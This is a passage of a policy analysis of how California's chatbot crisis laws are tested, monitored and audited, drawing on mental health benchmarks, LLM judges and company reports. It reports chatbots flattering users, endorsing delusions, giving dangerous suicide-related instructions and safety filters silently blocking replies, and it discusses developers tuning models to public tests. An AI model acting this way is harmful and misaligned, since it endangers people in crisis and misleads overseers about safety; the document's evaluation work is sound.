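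The models were much better at avoiding harm than at helping. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for harmless replies but only 46.0% of those for de-escalation, and models did not do noticeably better as the user's situation became more urgent. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step for connecting the user with help. But Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them. The criteria describe good practice and not just the minimum, so most of these replies would probably satisfy a law that required only signposting.

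One model in the study returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The filter blocked 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. An older kind of test, which checks only whether a model refuses dangerous requests, would have counted every missing reply as a success.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) covers more dangers. It used simulated users and 200 fixed case descriptions involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, sometimes in combination, along with cases that involved no risk. Conversations ran for up to 20 turns. *K-Bench* tested 33 models in 125 configurations, each a model with a particular system prompt and reasoning setting. Scores for handling risk ranged from 52.4 to 96.1 out of 100, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. Almost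 every configuration did well on basic clinical judgement, but scores for exploring the risk, for example by asking how immediate it was, varied far more, from 22.1 to 93.1.

The top scores on K-Bench look better than those on DistressBench partly because K-Bench treats missing referrals more leniently. If a K-Bench conversation reaches its 20-turn limit before the chatbot makes a referral, the judge marks that item as not applicable and the chatbot loses no credit. DistressBench scores only the last reply, so a chatbot can lose credit even if it mentioned a helpline two messages earlier. The same chatbot can therefore get quite different marks on the two tests.

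Neither of these tests is designed to show whether a chatbot feeds delusions over time. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests for this using transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from their conversations with chatbots. It uses 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long. The model being tested replies to each user message, and an LLM judge checks the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or attributing grand significance to the user's ideas. The test then discards the reply and continues with the original conversation.

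Delusion-linked behaviour appeared in 11% of GPT-5.4 mini's replies and 70% of those from Grok 4.20 without reasoning, compared with 86% in the original conversations. These are not rates for ordinary use, because the researchers chose stretches of conversation that contained such behaviour. Newer and larger models were not reliably safer, which is a reason to test each release. Long conversation histories also made some behaviours worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal ideation rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

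| Test | Who supplies the user's messages | Amount of material | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | A language model playing 100 personas | 200 conversations of up to 30 turns | A profile of 20 figures for each chatbot |
| DistressBench | Clinicians, in advance | 718 conversations of one to five user messages | Median of 71.4% of weighted criteria met |
| K-Bench | A language model following 200 case descriptions | 200 conversations of up to 20 turns | Risk scores from 52.4 to 96.1 out of 100 |
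| DelusionEval | 18 real users | 589 stretches of up to 20 messages | Delusion-linked behaviour in 11% to 70% of replies |

Adam's Law concerns children, for whom the public tests are less informative. In DistressBench, models scored 70.7% with users under 18 and 71.0% with adults, but Rein and colleagues warn that the younger users' conversations had no special criteria for the help a minor needs. The similar scores therefore don't show that the advice suited a 14-year-old. Eating disorders, which Adam's Law also mentions, may need their own test. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that chatbots tested by the company mpathic handled explicit suicide risk better than disordered eating, where they missed subtle signs. The eating disorder test included cues that the user presented as dieting, discipline or fitness.

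### What OpenAI reports about its own tests

Companies run their own tests before release. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that compliance on prompts related to psychosis rose from 27% to 92% with the October 2025 update of GPT-5. That figure, like OpenAI's 91% for suicide and self-harm, comes from an automated test on difficult conversations, so it doesn't measure how often users with psychosis get a safe reply in ordinary use.

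OpenAI also published two other measures of the same update:

| Measure | Fall in undesired replies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test | 89% (from 73% to 8% of replies) | More than 1,000 difficult conversations |
| Estimate from live use | 65% | Challenging mental health conversations in recent traffic |
| Experts' ratings | 39% compared with GPT-4o | A sample of 677 |

All three estimates point to a real improvement, but they differ on its size. The experts compared the new model with GPT-4o, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the others. The choice of test cases may explain some of the remaining difference. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says OpenAI built its new mental health evaluations around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. If OpenAI chose the 1,000 conversations in the same way, the selection partly caused the old model's low score, and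 the rise exaggerates the improvement for ordinary users. The estimate from live use is a better measure of that improvement, although outsiders cannot check it.

The addendum also describes a narrower test of whether a model avoids content that OpenAI disallows when a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. This is worth measuring, but a model could pass without helping the user. The gap in DistressBench between harmless replies and de-escalation shows that a good score for avoiding harmful content is weak evidence that a chatbot helps. An operator that reports only such a score in its risk assessment would leave out the behaviour that crisis laws require.

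### Language models as judges

Every test above depends at least partly on an LLM judge, and a bad judge can make a dangerous chatbot look safe. This happened in the early development of VERA-MH. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), the first judge gave a rating of "best practice" 88% of the time, while clinicians gave it 46% of the time. After the developers broke the rubric into narrow questions, a later version of the judge agreed with clinicians much better.

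A judge may also favour replies from its own model family. Bentley and colleagues found mixed evidence of this. They suggest that no model should judge itself and that testers should pool ratings from several models. Rein and colleagues took the majority vote of three judges from different companies, and the ranking of the 25 models barely changed when they replaced all three.

High average agreement with clinicians can hide lower agreement on some questions. K-Bench's judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, more often than any two clinicians matched each other. On the severity of suicide risk, however, it matched the consensus only 77.5% of the time, and pairs of clinicians agreed only 65.7% of the time. An operator should therefore report how often its judge catches the worst replies, because a minimum standard depends on those replies.

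Reply length can also distort scores, because longer replies have more chances to meet each criterion. The replies of DistressBench's leading model had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models. Adjusting for length moved that model from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes space, but few people in crisis will read 747 words. Rein and colleagues concede that their scores are only weakly linked to clinicians' overall view of a reply. Testers could address this by having clinicians rate some replies as a whole as well as against each criterion. None of these tests measured whether a good reply leads anyone to seek help, and clinicians' ratings wouldn't show that either.

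### Simulated users

Simulated users have an advantage over scripted ones, such as those in the Oxford study of dispersed cues, because they can answer the chatbot's questions. But they may not behave like people in distress. Clinicians who reviewed VERA-MH's simulated users found their communication only somewhat realistic. The simulated users often didn't follow instructions to disclose a lot or a little, and the clinicians' ratings matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time. This is a serious flaw because people who hold back are the hardest to detect. If simulated users disclose more readily than real ones, tests will overstate the chatbot's ability to detect people at risk.

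Vowels and colleagues compared the language of their simulated users with that of real people in 50 conversations with a mental health chatbot, and found substantial overlap. But the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison can't show that the simulated suicidal users are realistic.

Real transcripts avoid this problem but create others. Moore and colleagues had only 18 participants, whose experiences may not represent those of other users, and protecting their privacy took a lot of manual work. The user's next message in a transcript also responds to the original chatbot, not the one being tested, so the test cannot show whether a better reply would have calmed the person down.

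Using both methods is probably best. Simulated users can test many situations cheaply, and a smaller set of real conversations can show whether the simulation misses anything important. Operators have records of far more real conversations than any university does, and Moore and colleagues hope that organisations with such data will run the same kind of test. California's June draft would have encouraged such testing by requiring data from actual use, at least for chatbots already on the market.

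### Training to the test

A developer that knows a test can train its model to pass without making it safer in unfamiliar conversations. VERA-MH creates new conversations for every run, which prevents a model from memorising answers, but its personas and rubric are public. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could tune a model to them, or run the test repeatedly and publish the best result. Unless an independent party verifies the settings, a reported score could be very weak evidence that a model is safe.

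Test makers usually keep some material secret so that developers cannot tune their models to the test. Vowels and colleagues publish K-Bench's methods and scores but withhold the case descriptions, scoring examples and transcripts. Rein and colleagues publish half of DistressBench and will score a developer's model on the private half on request. Outsiders cannot check whether hidden cases are fair, however, and an operator that fails may not learn enough to fix the problem. Publishing half the cases is a sensible compromise because operators can use them to find faults, while scores on the hidden half show whether the improvement carries over to new conversations.

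Adam's Law doesn't require an unpublished test or an independent tester. An operator that tuned its model to a public benchmark could cite the resulting score, as long as it explained why it had run no other evaluation. A legislature that wanted more reliable scores could require operators to submit each new release to an outside body for testing on unpublished cases.

### Bare models and finished products

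Most of these tests, like the Oxford study, examine the bare model through an API instead of the finished product. VERA-MH is designed to assess only the text of the reply. A product with good safeguards around a mediocre model would therefore score lower than it should.

Tests of a bare model may also understate the danger to real users. When Moore and colleagues replayed the transcripts to GPT-4o through the API, it showed delusion-linked behaviour in 50.3% of replies, compared with 86.2% in the original conversations, most of which had involved the same model. Part of the difference was expected, because the researchers had selected conversations that went badly. But they suggest that system prompts, memory and other features of the original product may also have contributed.

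A system prompt alone can substantially change a model's safety. In K-Bench, a prompt telling the model to behave therapeutically raised one IBM model's risk score by 17.9 points and lowered an Nvidia model's by 6.1. Across 61 comparisons, the prompt lowered the score in 37 and raised it in 24. An operator that licenses a well-tested model and has it play a devoted girlfriend can't assume that the supplier's results still apply.

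Under Adam's Law, the assessment must cover the "design, configuration, and operation of the companion chatbot", so a supplier's score for the model alone should not be enough. The operator should run at least some of its tests in the app, on a child's account, with the settings and memory a child would have. Liu and colleagues tested consumer apps this way, so it is feasible, though slower than using an API. The operator would need to keep the tests separate from its live alert system so that simulated crises don't take up its reviewers' time.

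Testing would also need to include some accounts with long histories. A child who has talked to the same companion every evening for months has given it many memories to draw on, which a new test account lacks. DelusionEval's results suggest that safeguards can weaken with longer histories, and tests that use only new accounts would not detect this.

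## Duties after release: monitoring, incident reports and audits

A test before release covers one version of a chatbot, usually on a new account. After release, the operator may change the model every few months, users build up long histories, and some use the product in ways nobody tested. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of an update that went wrong, OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

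### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Such replies are most dangerous for someone who is becoming delusional or suicidal.

OpenAI traced the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. Users sometimes prefer agreement, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. It also saw cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory does so generally.

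Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' approval. That approval was poor evidence of safety, since people tend to like sycophantic models.

OpenAI noticed the fault by monitoring early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Outside researchers therefore had no particular reason to test the model again.

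Three days is a quick response, but this fault was easy to see because it affected ordinary conversations. A fault that appeared only in conversations with suicidal users would barely change the average rating across hundreds of millions of people. If the chatbot endorsed a user's delusion, that user might give the reply a thumbs-up.

### Testing again after an update

An operator can look for such faults by running the same tests on the old and new versions. OpenAI did this in October 2025, when it compared an August version of GPT-5 with its replacement. The Decoder reported that compliance in conversations about emotional dependence rose from 50% to 97%.

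Updates can also improve one kind of behaviour while making another worse. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scripted conversations five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an LLM judge scored the replies out of 10. The average score for crisis detection rose from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini. The average for avoiding harmful or overreaching advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28, and in a conversation about panic attacks it fell from 9.68 to 7.64. The combined score hardly changed, so a regulator who saw only that figure would have missed both shifts. Keeman and Keeman's company makes the scoring tool. The study also compared a full-sized older model with small newer ones, so the results may partly reflect model size.

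Adam's Law requires a new risk assessment before each substantial modification. In the text on CalMatters, the operator first decides whether an update is material enough to count. A company that expected a subtle change, as OpenAI did in April 2025, could conclude in good faith that no assessment was due. A better rule would require a short, fixed set of tests after every change to the model or system prompt, and a full assessment if the scores changed. VERA-MH is cheap enough to run that often, but operators would need another test for sycophancy and delusions.

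Operators that license a model also need contracts that guarantee notice of updates, because the supplier may otherwise change the model without telling them. The law sets no date for reassessing a chatbot that the operator has not changed. Earlier drafts required a yearly assessment, which would have given operators a reason to check for the effects of long chat histories and new habits of use on an unchanged product.

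### What California will count

SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbot platforms to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. Under the text from the California Legislature, each report must contain:

- the number of crisis referral notifications that the operator issued in the preceding calendar year;
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users;
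- its protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions.

The first reports should therefore cover 2026. They must not include users' personal information, and the office must post data from them on its website.

The referral count is the only number in the report, and it reveals very little about safety. Suppose that two operators each have 1,500 users at risk of suicide:

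| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk users who received a referral | 1,400 | 200 |
| Referrals to those users | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Referrals to users not at risk | 600 | 1,000 |
| At-risk users missed | 100 | 1,300 |
| Total in the annual report | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Suppose two operators report displaying the same number of helpline messages. Operator A identifies nearly every user at risk, while Operator B misses most of them and repeats the message to the few it identifies. Their reports would not show this difference, whether anyone called a helpline, or whether the chatbot said something harmful just after displaying the number.

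Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. A rise from one year to the next could come from more users, more distress, better detection or a lower threshold. The law does not require operators to state how many users they have, so readers cannot calculate a rate.

Operators may also count referrals differently, because SB 243 does not define "referral". One company might count every reply that mentions a helpline, while another counts only a separate notice on the screen. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises companies to adopt a standardised definition and to keep logs that can support the total. The Office of Suicide Prevention could improve the data considerably by publishing a definition before companies build their logs, if it has the authority.

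An earlier version of the bill would have produced better information. It would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often a chatbot raised the subject of suicide with a user, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The second figure would have been especially useful because it concerns the chatbot's behaviour, but it would have needed careful interpretation because a chatbot may also raise the subject to check on a user's safety.

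That version also required regular independent audits, which the Assembly removed (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 243*, 2025). The same document quotes the California State Association of Psychiatrists, which supported the bill partly because operators would report the suicidal ideation they detected among minors. The final law does not require operators to count these detections or break them down by age. It does require them to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". This requirement may be left over from the earlier version, because the report no longer includes any such measurement.

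### Incident reports and preserved conversations

From July 2027, Adam's Law requires operators that allow children to provide a public mechanism for third parties, such as teachers or parents, to report child safety incidents directly to the company. The Attorney General must also open a separate channel for consumer complaints about companion chatbots by 1 January 2028. This channel isn't limited to children, so the family of an adult could use it.

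The statute does not require the operator to answer a report, investigate it or pass it to the state. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June 2026 draft would have let people who used the operator's channel read other reports made there. A parent could have learned, for example, that 40 other families had described the same fault. Under the final law, only the operator is sure to see such a pattern, unless enough families also complain to the Attorney General.

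Neither SB 243 nor Adam's Law requires an operator to notify the state when it learns that a user has died. By contrast, Illinois requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having a reasonable basis to believe it occurred, according to a law firm's summary, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable public safety authority within 24 hours. The Illinois law addresses different risks, but it shows that a legislature can set a short reporting deadline that doesn't depend on proof of what caused the harm.

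California requires an operator to preserve evidence once it has notified a parent of an imminent threat, or must notify one after a child's death or serious self-harm. The operator must keep any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, in an exportable form, for at least three years. It may not delete the child's account during that time.

This leaves out some near misses. If an operator responds to an imminent threat by connecting the child to a helpline instead of notifying a parent, the preservation duty does not appear to apply. If the child then recovers, the operator may delete a conversation that could have shown what worked or what nearly went wrong.

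The duty also covers too little of the child's history. A chatbot may spend months flattering a teenager and discouraging her from seeing friends before anyone mentions self-harm. Those earlier conversations may not "indicate" a risk of self-harm by themselves, but an investigator would want to read them. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) compares secure conversation logs to an aircraft's flight recorder and suggests that cryptographic signatures could support a later review, presumably by showing that nobody had altered the chatbot's replies. The logs would also need to identify the model version, the system prompt and the memories in use. Without these details, an investigator could not run the same product again to find out why the chatbot replied as it did.

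### Independent audits

For a companion chatbot already on the market, the first independent child safety audit is due by 1 January 2029, and the operator must repeat it every two years. An extra audit is due before a substantial modification if the operator's own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. OpenAI's April 2025 update would probably not have required an extra audit, because the company's tests before launch looked good. Extra audits would therefore tend to happen only after a company had already found a problem.

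After each audit, the operator has 30 business days to send the Attorney General a summary, which a responsible officer must confirm is accurate. It must also publish a high-level summary within 90 days. The operator keeps the full report unless the Attorney General requests it "for cause". The report remains confidential even then, though the state may use it for enforcement. This protects trade secrets, but it also means the operator writes the summary that would most naturally give the state cause to request the full report. Complaints from families may be more useful for establishing cause.

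The legislature weakened these provisions considerably over the summer of 2026:

| Provision | June draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of audits | Every year | Every two years |
| Sent to the Attorney General | Full report | Summary, with the full report available for cause |
| Public information | Annual report by the Attorney General | Summary on each operator's website |
| Researchers | Access to anonymised, aggregated audit data | No provision |

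Auditing every two years is defensible for a company's written procedures, which change slowly, but it is too infrequent for a chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

A second statute, AB 1405, changes who may carry out the audits. Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, and the second applies if AB 1405 became law and takes effect by 1 January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, so the second version should apply. That version drops most of the detailed rules on auditors' independence and leaves them to AB 1405.

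*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires auditors to register with California's Government Operations Agency from 1 January 2029. A registered auditor may not review its own work or have a financial interest that would be expected to impair its independence. It may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Its report must describe the limits of the audit and, where appropriate, recommend a remedy for each deficiency. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules mainly by following their professional standards.

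The switch to AB 1405 also has drawbacks. The unused version of Adam's Law would have required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, and the official summary still mentions this. The version that should apply does not require this certification, and AB 1405 requires only a signed and dated statement that the audit followed its rules. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final text bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

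Companies will have to carry out most of the first audits during 2028 to meet the January 2029 deadline, but the agency doesn't have to open its register of auditors until the day of that deadline. The independence rules in AB 1405 bind registered auditors, so in 2028 Adam's Law would still require an "independent third-party auditor" but without the detailed rules that define the term. The agency could largely close this gap by opening the register a year early and encouraging companies to choose from it.

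Auditors will also need standards to audit against. AB 1405 directs them to use widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, but probably none yet exist for how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal child. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed AB 1405 and a related law partly because national and international AI standards were still developing. The first audits are therefore likely to vary in quality. The case for delaying them is weaker, because auditors can check whether a company followed its own protocol even before anyone agrees on the best one.

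### Who escapes the audits until 2032

The audit exemption depends on an operator's gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Google, Meta and OpenAI are all far above the $500 million threshold, so their chatbots will need audits if they count as companions and allow children.

Most specialist companion apps are probably exempt. A legislative committee's analysis cites an estimate of more than 100 such apps in use worldwide but gives the number of operators in California as unknown. Few of these companies publish their revenue, and the law does not require exempt operators to identify themselves, so a definite list of exempt apps is impossible. Character.AI's revenue is probably below the threshold, since a company with sales of half a billion dollars would be unlikely to face bankruptcy.

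Revenue is a poor measure of danger, and a threshold based on the number of child users would match the risk more closely. A free app can attract a million teenagers while earning very little, and an app that simulates a romantic partner may carry more risk per user than a general-purpose assistant from a much larger company. The revenue exemption does address a real problem. The American Innovators Network argued that the bill imposed disproportionate costs on startups, and a fixed audit fee is a greater burden on a small firm. Small operators below the child-user threshold could therefore have a shorter audit.

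Exempt operators must still assess risks, run a crisis response protocol, accept incident reports and preserve conversations, but until 2032 no independent auditor has to check that they do.

### Lessons from medicines

Medicines regulators have long assumed that trials before approval will miss some harms. In the UK, patients and health professionals can report a suspected side effect to the medicines regulator, the MHRA, through its Yellow Card scheme, without having to prove that the drug caused it. *An Echo Chamber of One* proposes adapting the scheme to mental health harms from AI, and *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register open to professionals, consumers and families.

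Without such a scheme, researchers have to use whatever accounts reach them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examined 185 reports from people who believed that chatbots had contributed to mental health harms. It relied on these reports because no surveillance data existed, and it warns that a self-selected collection cannot show how common the harms are or whether chatbots caused them.

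News coverage is no better as a substitute, because it doesn't reliably track the number of incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) searched an OECD database of AI incidents for relevant US cases involving suicide or self-harm, and found eight in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Chatbot use also grew. The paper cites a survey in which 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information by December 2025, twice the share in 2024. That doubling alone would not explain a nearly tenfold rise in reported cases, but the first lawsuits also made journalists far more likely to cover them. The true number of incidents could have risen much less than the coverage, or could have been high all along.

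A Yellow Card scheme for chatbots would share some of these weaknesses. Many people would not report, and publicity would bring in waves of reports about one product. Such schemes are useful mainly for spotting unusual clusters that deserve investigation, such as ten similar accounts of mania in the week after an update. Investigators would have one advantage over those who study drug reactions, because a transcript can show exactly what the chatbot wrote. But a drug keeps the same formula for years, whereas a chatbot may run with different memories, settings and even models for two people on the same day. Each report would need to record those details, and the operator would have to supply most of them.

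### A usable measure of outcomes

A register can reveal new kinds of harm, but it cannot show how often a chatbot fails, because nobody knows how many conversations went well. The incident-monitoring paper offers a much better starting point with this question: when US users seek support about suicidal ideation or self-harm, in how many conversations per year do AI systems encourage these or fail to discourage them? The question defines the people, product, failure and period. Dividing the answer by the total number of these support-seeking conversations would give a rate that a regulator could compare between products and versions.

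*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) proposes that operators report further measures to state attorneys general, including the rates of false positives and missed cases and the time it takes to hand a user over to human help. Operators would also have to report warning signs of dependency, because the chatbot may already have displaced other sources of support by the time a crisis safeguard activates.

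An operator could count how many users tapped a helpline link, and the helpline could count how many stayed on the line, but neither count would measure whether the referral helped. Researchers would have to ask people whether they were safer a week later. They could do that with volunteers who agreed in advance to follow-up questions, although the people in the worst distress might be the least likely to answer.

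Independent researchers would need more than the June draft offered. Aggregated audit data would mostly describe company procedures, but the important evidence is in the conversations. One workable arrangement would let approved researchers write an analysis, run it on the operator's systems and take away only the totals. They would need the right to publish their results without the operator's approval. They would also need access to old versions of the model, since Keeman and Keeman could test GPT-4o only because OpenAI still offered it to developers after deciding to retire it.

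### The privacy cost

Some monitoring takes away almost none of users' privacy. Software can count referrals without anyone reading a message, and test accounts can show how often a chatbot misses simulated distress. Real users whose distress the detector missed are harder to find, because they are hidden among users who are not in distress.

In the earlier illustration of a chatbot with one billion weekly users, the least accurate detector left about 989 million users unflagged, of whom 75,000, or roughly one in 13,000, were at risk. Reviewers who chose unflagged users at random would have to read the conversations of about 1.3 million people to find 100 who were at risk.

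Operators can reduce that number by sampling mostly from users who scored just below the threshold. They would still need some random sampling, because the most worrying misses are people whose distress the system barely detected. CCIA objected on privacy grounds even to the PAUSE Act's review of flagged conversations, and random sampling is harder to justify to individual users, who have given no sign of being in danger. Removing names helps only a little, since people identify themselves in what they write about their jobs, families and illnesses. It would be fairer to recruit volunteers for the random sample and use automated analysis for everyone else, although volunteers may not be typical.

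The preservation requirement affects fewer people, but it keeps the most painful things they have written. A girl who harmed herself at 14 and recovered could not have the account deleted until the three years had passed. Adam's Law also does not stop parents from requesting a child's personal information where California's privacy law allows it, and the record may include what she wrote about them. The legislature was right to require preservation, because families and investigators would otherwise depend on whatever the company chose to keep. It should also have required operators to store these records separately, log everyone who opens them, and delete them once the period ends and they are not needed for a legal case.

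## How the pass mark is chosen

The pass mark is the worst test result at which an operator may still offer the product. A test can measure how often a chatbot gives a harmful reply, but somebody has to decide whether a rate of, say, 3% of conversations is acceptable. A regulator could base the pass mark on clinical consensus, the performance of a trained human, or the performance of the best current product. It could also weigh the product's harms against its benefits. California's legislature instead bargained over the required level of safety, and the resulting law contains no number.

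The choice of method matters because a product can pass under one rule and fail under another on exactly the same results.

### Three rules applied to MIRROR-Eval

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) introduced a test called MIRROR-Eval in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. The test comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. A language model played six people in crisis, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each persona had ten 20-turn conversations with each of eight chatbots at each of two stages, suicidal ideation and explicit suicidal planning, for a total of 960 conversations.

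The eight were four general-purpose assistants, the companion app Replika, and three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader"). The researchers used the public versions of these products, so the results reflect system prompts and other safeguards as well as the underlying models.

GPT-5.4 then judged every reply and could raise a red flag for any of nine harmful behaviours, such as glorifying suicide, denying that the user was at risk, or presenting the chatbot as better than human company. A reply could receive several flags, and kind or helpful passages did not cancel them.

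The table shows the results under three possible rules. Liao and colleagues count conversations with five or more flags as high-intensity harm, but the 20% cap is only an illustration.

| Product | Conversations with five or more flags | No flags allowed | Five or more flags in at most 20% of conversations | No flags for dangerous instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | Fail | Pass | Fail |
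| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Replika | 76.7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A rule that allows no harmful replies would fail every product. The judge raised at least one flag in 48.3% of GPT-5.5's conversations and 46.7% of Claude Sonnet 5's. Under this rule, a product would also be kept off the market if the judge mistakenly raised a single flag in 120 conversations.

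The 20% cap separates the products more usefully, but it counts every flag equally. About three-quarters of GPT-5.5's flags were for presenting itself as a substitute for human company. Claude Sonnet 5 had fewer flags overall, but about seven of them, across 60 planning conversations, were for giving dangerous instructions, while GPT-5.5 had none of that kind. A sensible standard would therefore set a limit close to zero for dangerous instructions and a looser one for less serious failures.

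GPT-5.5 narrowly stays under the cap, exceeding the five-flag line in 20 of its 120 conversations when the cap allows 24. With a sample that small, its true rate on this test could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 24%. A regulator who wanted to be 95% confident that a product's true rate was below 20% could allow only about 16 such conversations, and then only Claude Sonnet 5 would pass. Even that calculation assumes the conversations are independent, which ten conversations with the same persona probably aren't.

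The result also depends on how the regulator groups the conversations. GPT-5.5's rate was 23.3% at the ideation stage and 10.0% at the planning stage, so it would fail if the cap applied to each stage separately. Separate limits are probably better, because good handling of explicit plans doesn't help a user who has only hinted at one.

A pass mark for detection alone would be a bad substitute for any of these rules. Grok 4.3 fully recognised the risk in 85.0% of its conversations, but 82.5% of all its conversations contained five or more flags.

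MIRROR-Eval's limits matter more for a legal standard than for a ranking. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but the only judge of the conversations was an OpenAI model, which might have favoured GPT-5.5. Liao and colleagues don't report checking the judge's flags against clinicians' readings of the same conversations. The personas reflect life in Singapore, including its local form of English. The companies may have updated their products since the researchers tested them in mid-2026. The rates come from simulated crises, so they don't show how often these products harm people in ordinary use.

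### What clinicians agree on

One possible rule is that a product passes if qualified clinicians agree that its replies are acceptable. This rule is appealing because courts and hospitals already rely on professional opinion to decide what counts as adequate care, but clinicians may disagree about which replies are acceptable.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four models to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes and didn't know which model had written which reply. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure where 1 means perfect consistency. The researchers treat anything below 0.40 as poor.

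Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed about what a good reply is. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and not try again. The third gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on that quality. In 96% of the cases where the safety-minded psychiatrist gave a 4 for boundaries, the third gave a 2, and averaging those scores produces a 3 that neither would defend.

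They also tended to disagree more where the stakes were higher. Jafari and colleagues report the most disagreement on suicide and self-harm, although their figures show slightly more on replies that might reinforce hallucinations. Replies about ADHD produced the least. The researchers describe 5 as the best score on every scale but later treat high scores on the two harm scales as meaning more harm. Because of this inconsistency, it is unclear whether the psychiatrist who was strictest about boundaries, and who gave the highest scores on both harm scales, thought the replies very dangerous or almost harmless.

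The psychiatrists' low agreement is weaker evidence against a minimum standard than it seems. This measure of agreement falls when the replies are similar in quality, because raters have little real difference to detect. The psychiatrists' scores typically differed from their shared average by about half a point, so they might have agreed more often if asked only to identify the unacceptable replies.

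Narrower questions also help experts agree. The three clinicians who rated VERA-MH conversations for Bentley and colleagues reached agreement of 0.77 using a rubric built from specific failures, although they all worked for the same company. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support by language models, found that agreement varied with the quality being judged. Two experts rated 60 replies and agreed well on "Soothe" (0.80) but only moderately on "Endorse" (0.40). If endorsement is that hard to judge, experts may struggle most with replies that feed a delusion.

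A regulator would also need to check which measure of agreement a company reports, because chance matches are common when most replies fall into one category. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an LLM judge matched experts' verdicts on whether a reply was harmful in 78% to 87% of cases, but agreement was only 0.33 to 0.39 after a correction for chance matches.

Clinicians seem better at defining failures than at grading replies. At least five of MIRROR-Eval's six experts endorsed each of 15 of its 16 definitions of harmful and protective behaviour. Only four endorsed the other, "substituting professional care". Even perfect agreement on what counts as a failure wouldn't settle how many failures a product may have. Clinicians have no special authority on that question, which is partly about how much risk the public should accept.

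### What a trained human would achieve

A regulator could require a chatbot to do at least as well as a trained person who receives the same messages. In a comparison that Moore and other researchers published in 2025, therapists replied inappropriately 7% of the time, and the language models did so at least 20% of the time. Under this rule, the limit would have been 7% and every model would have failed.

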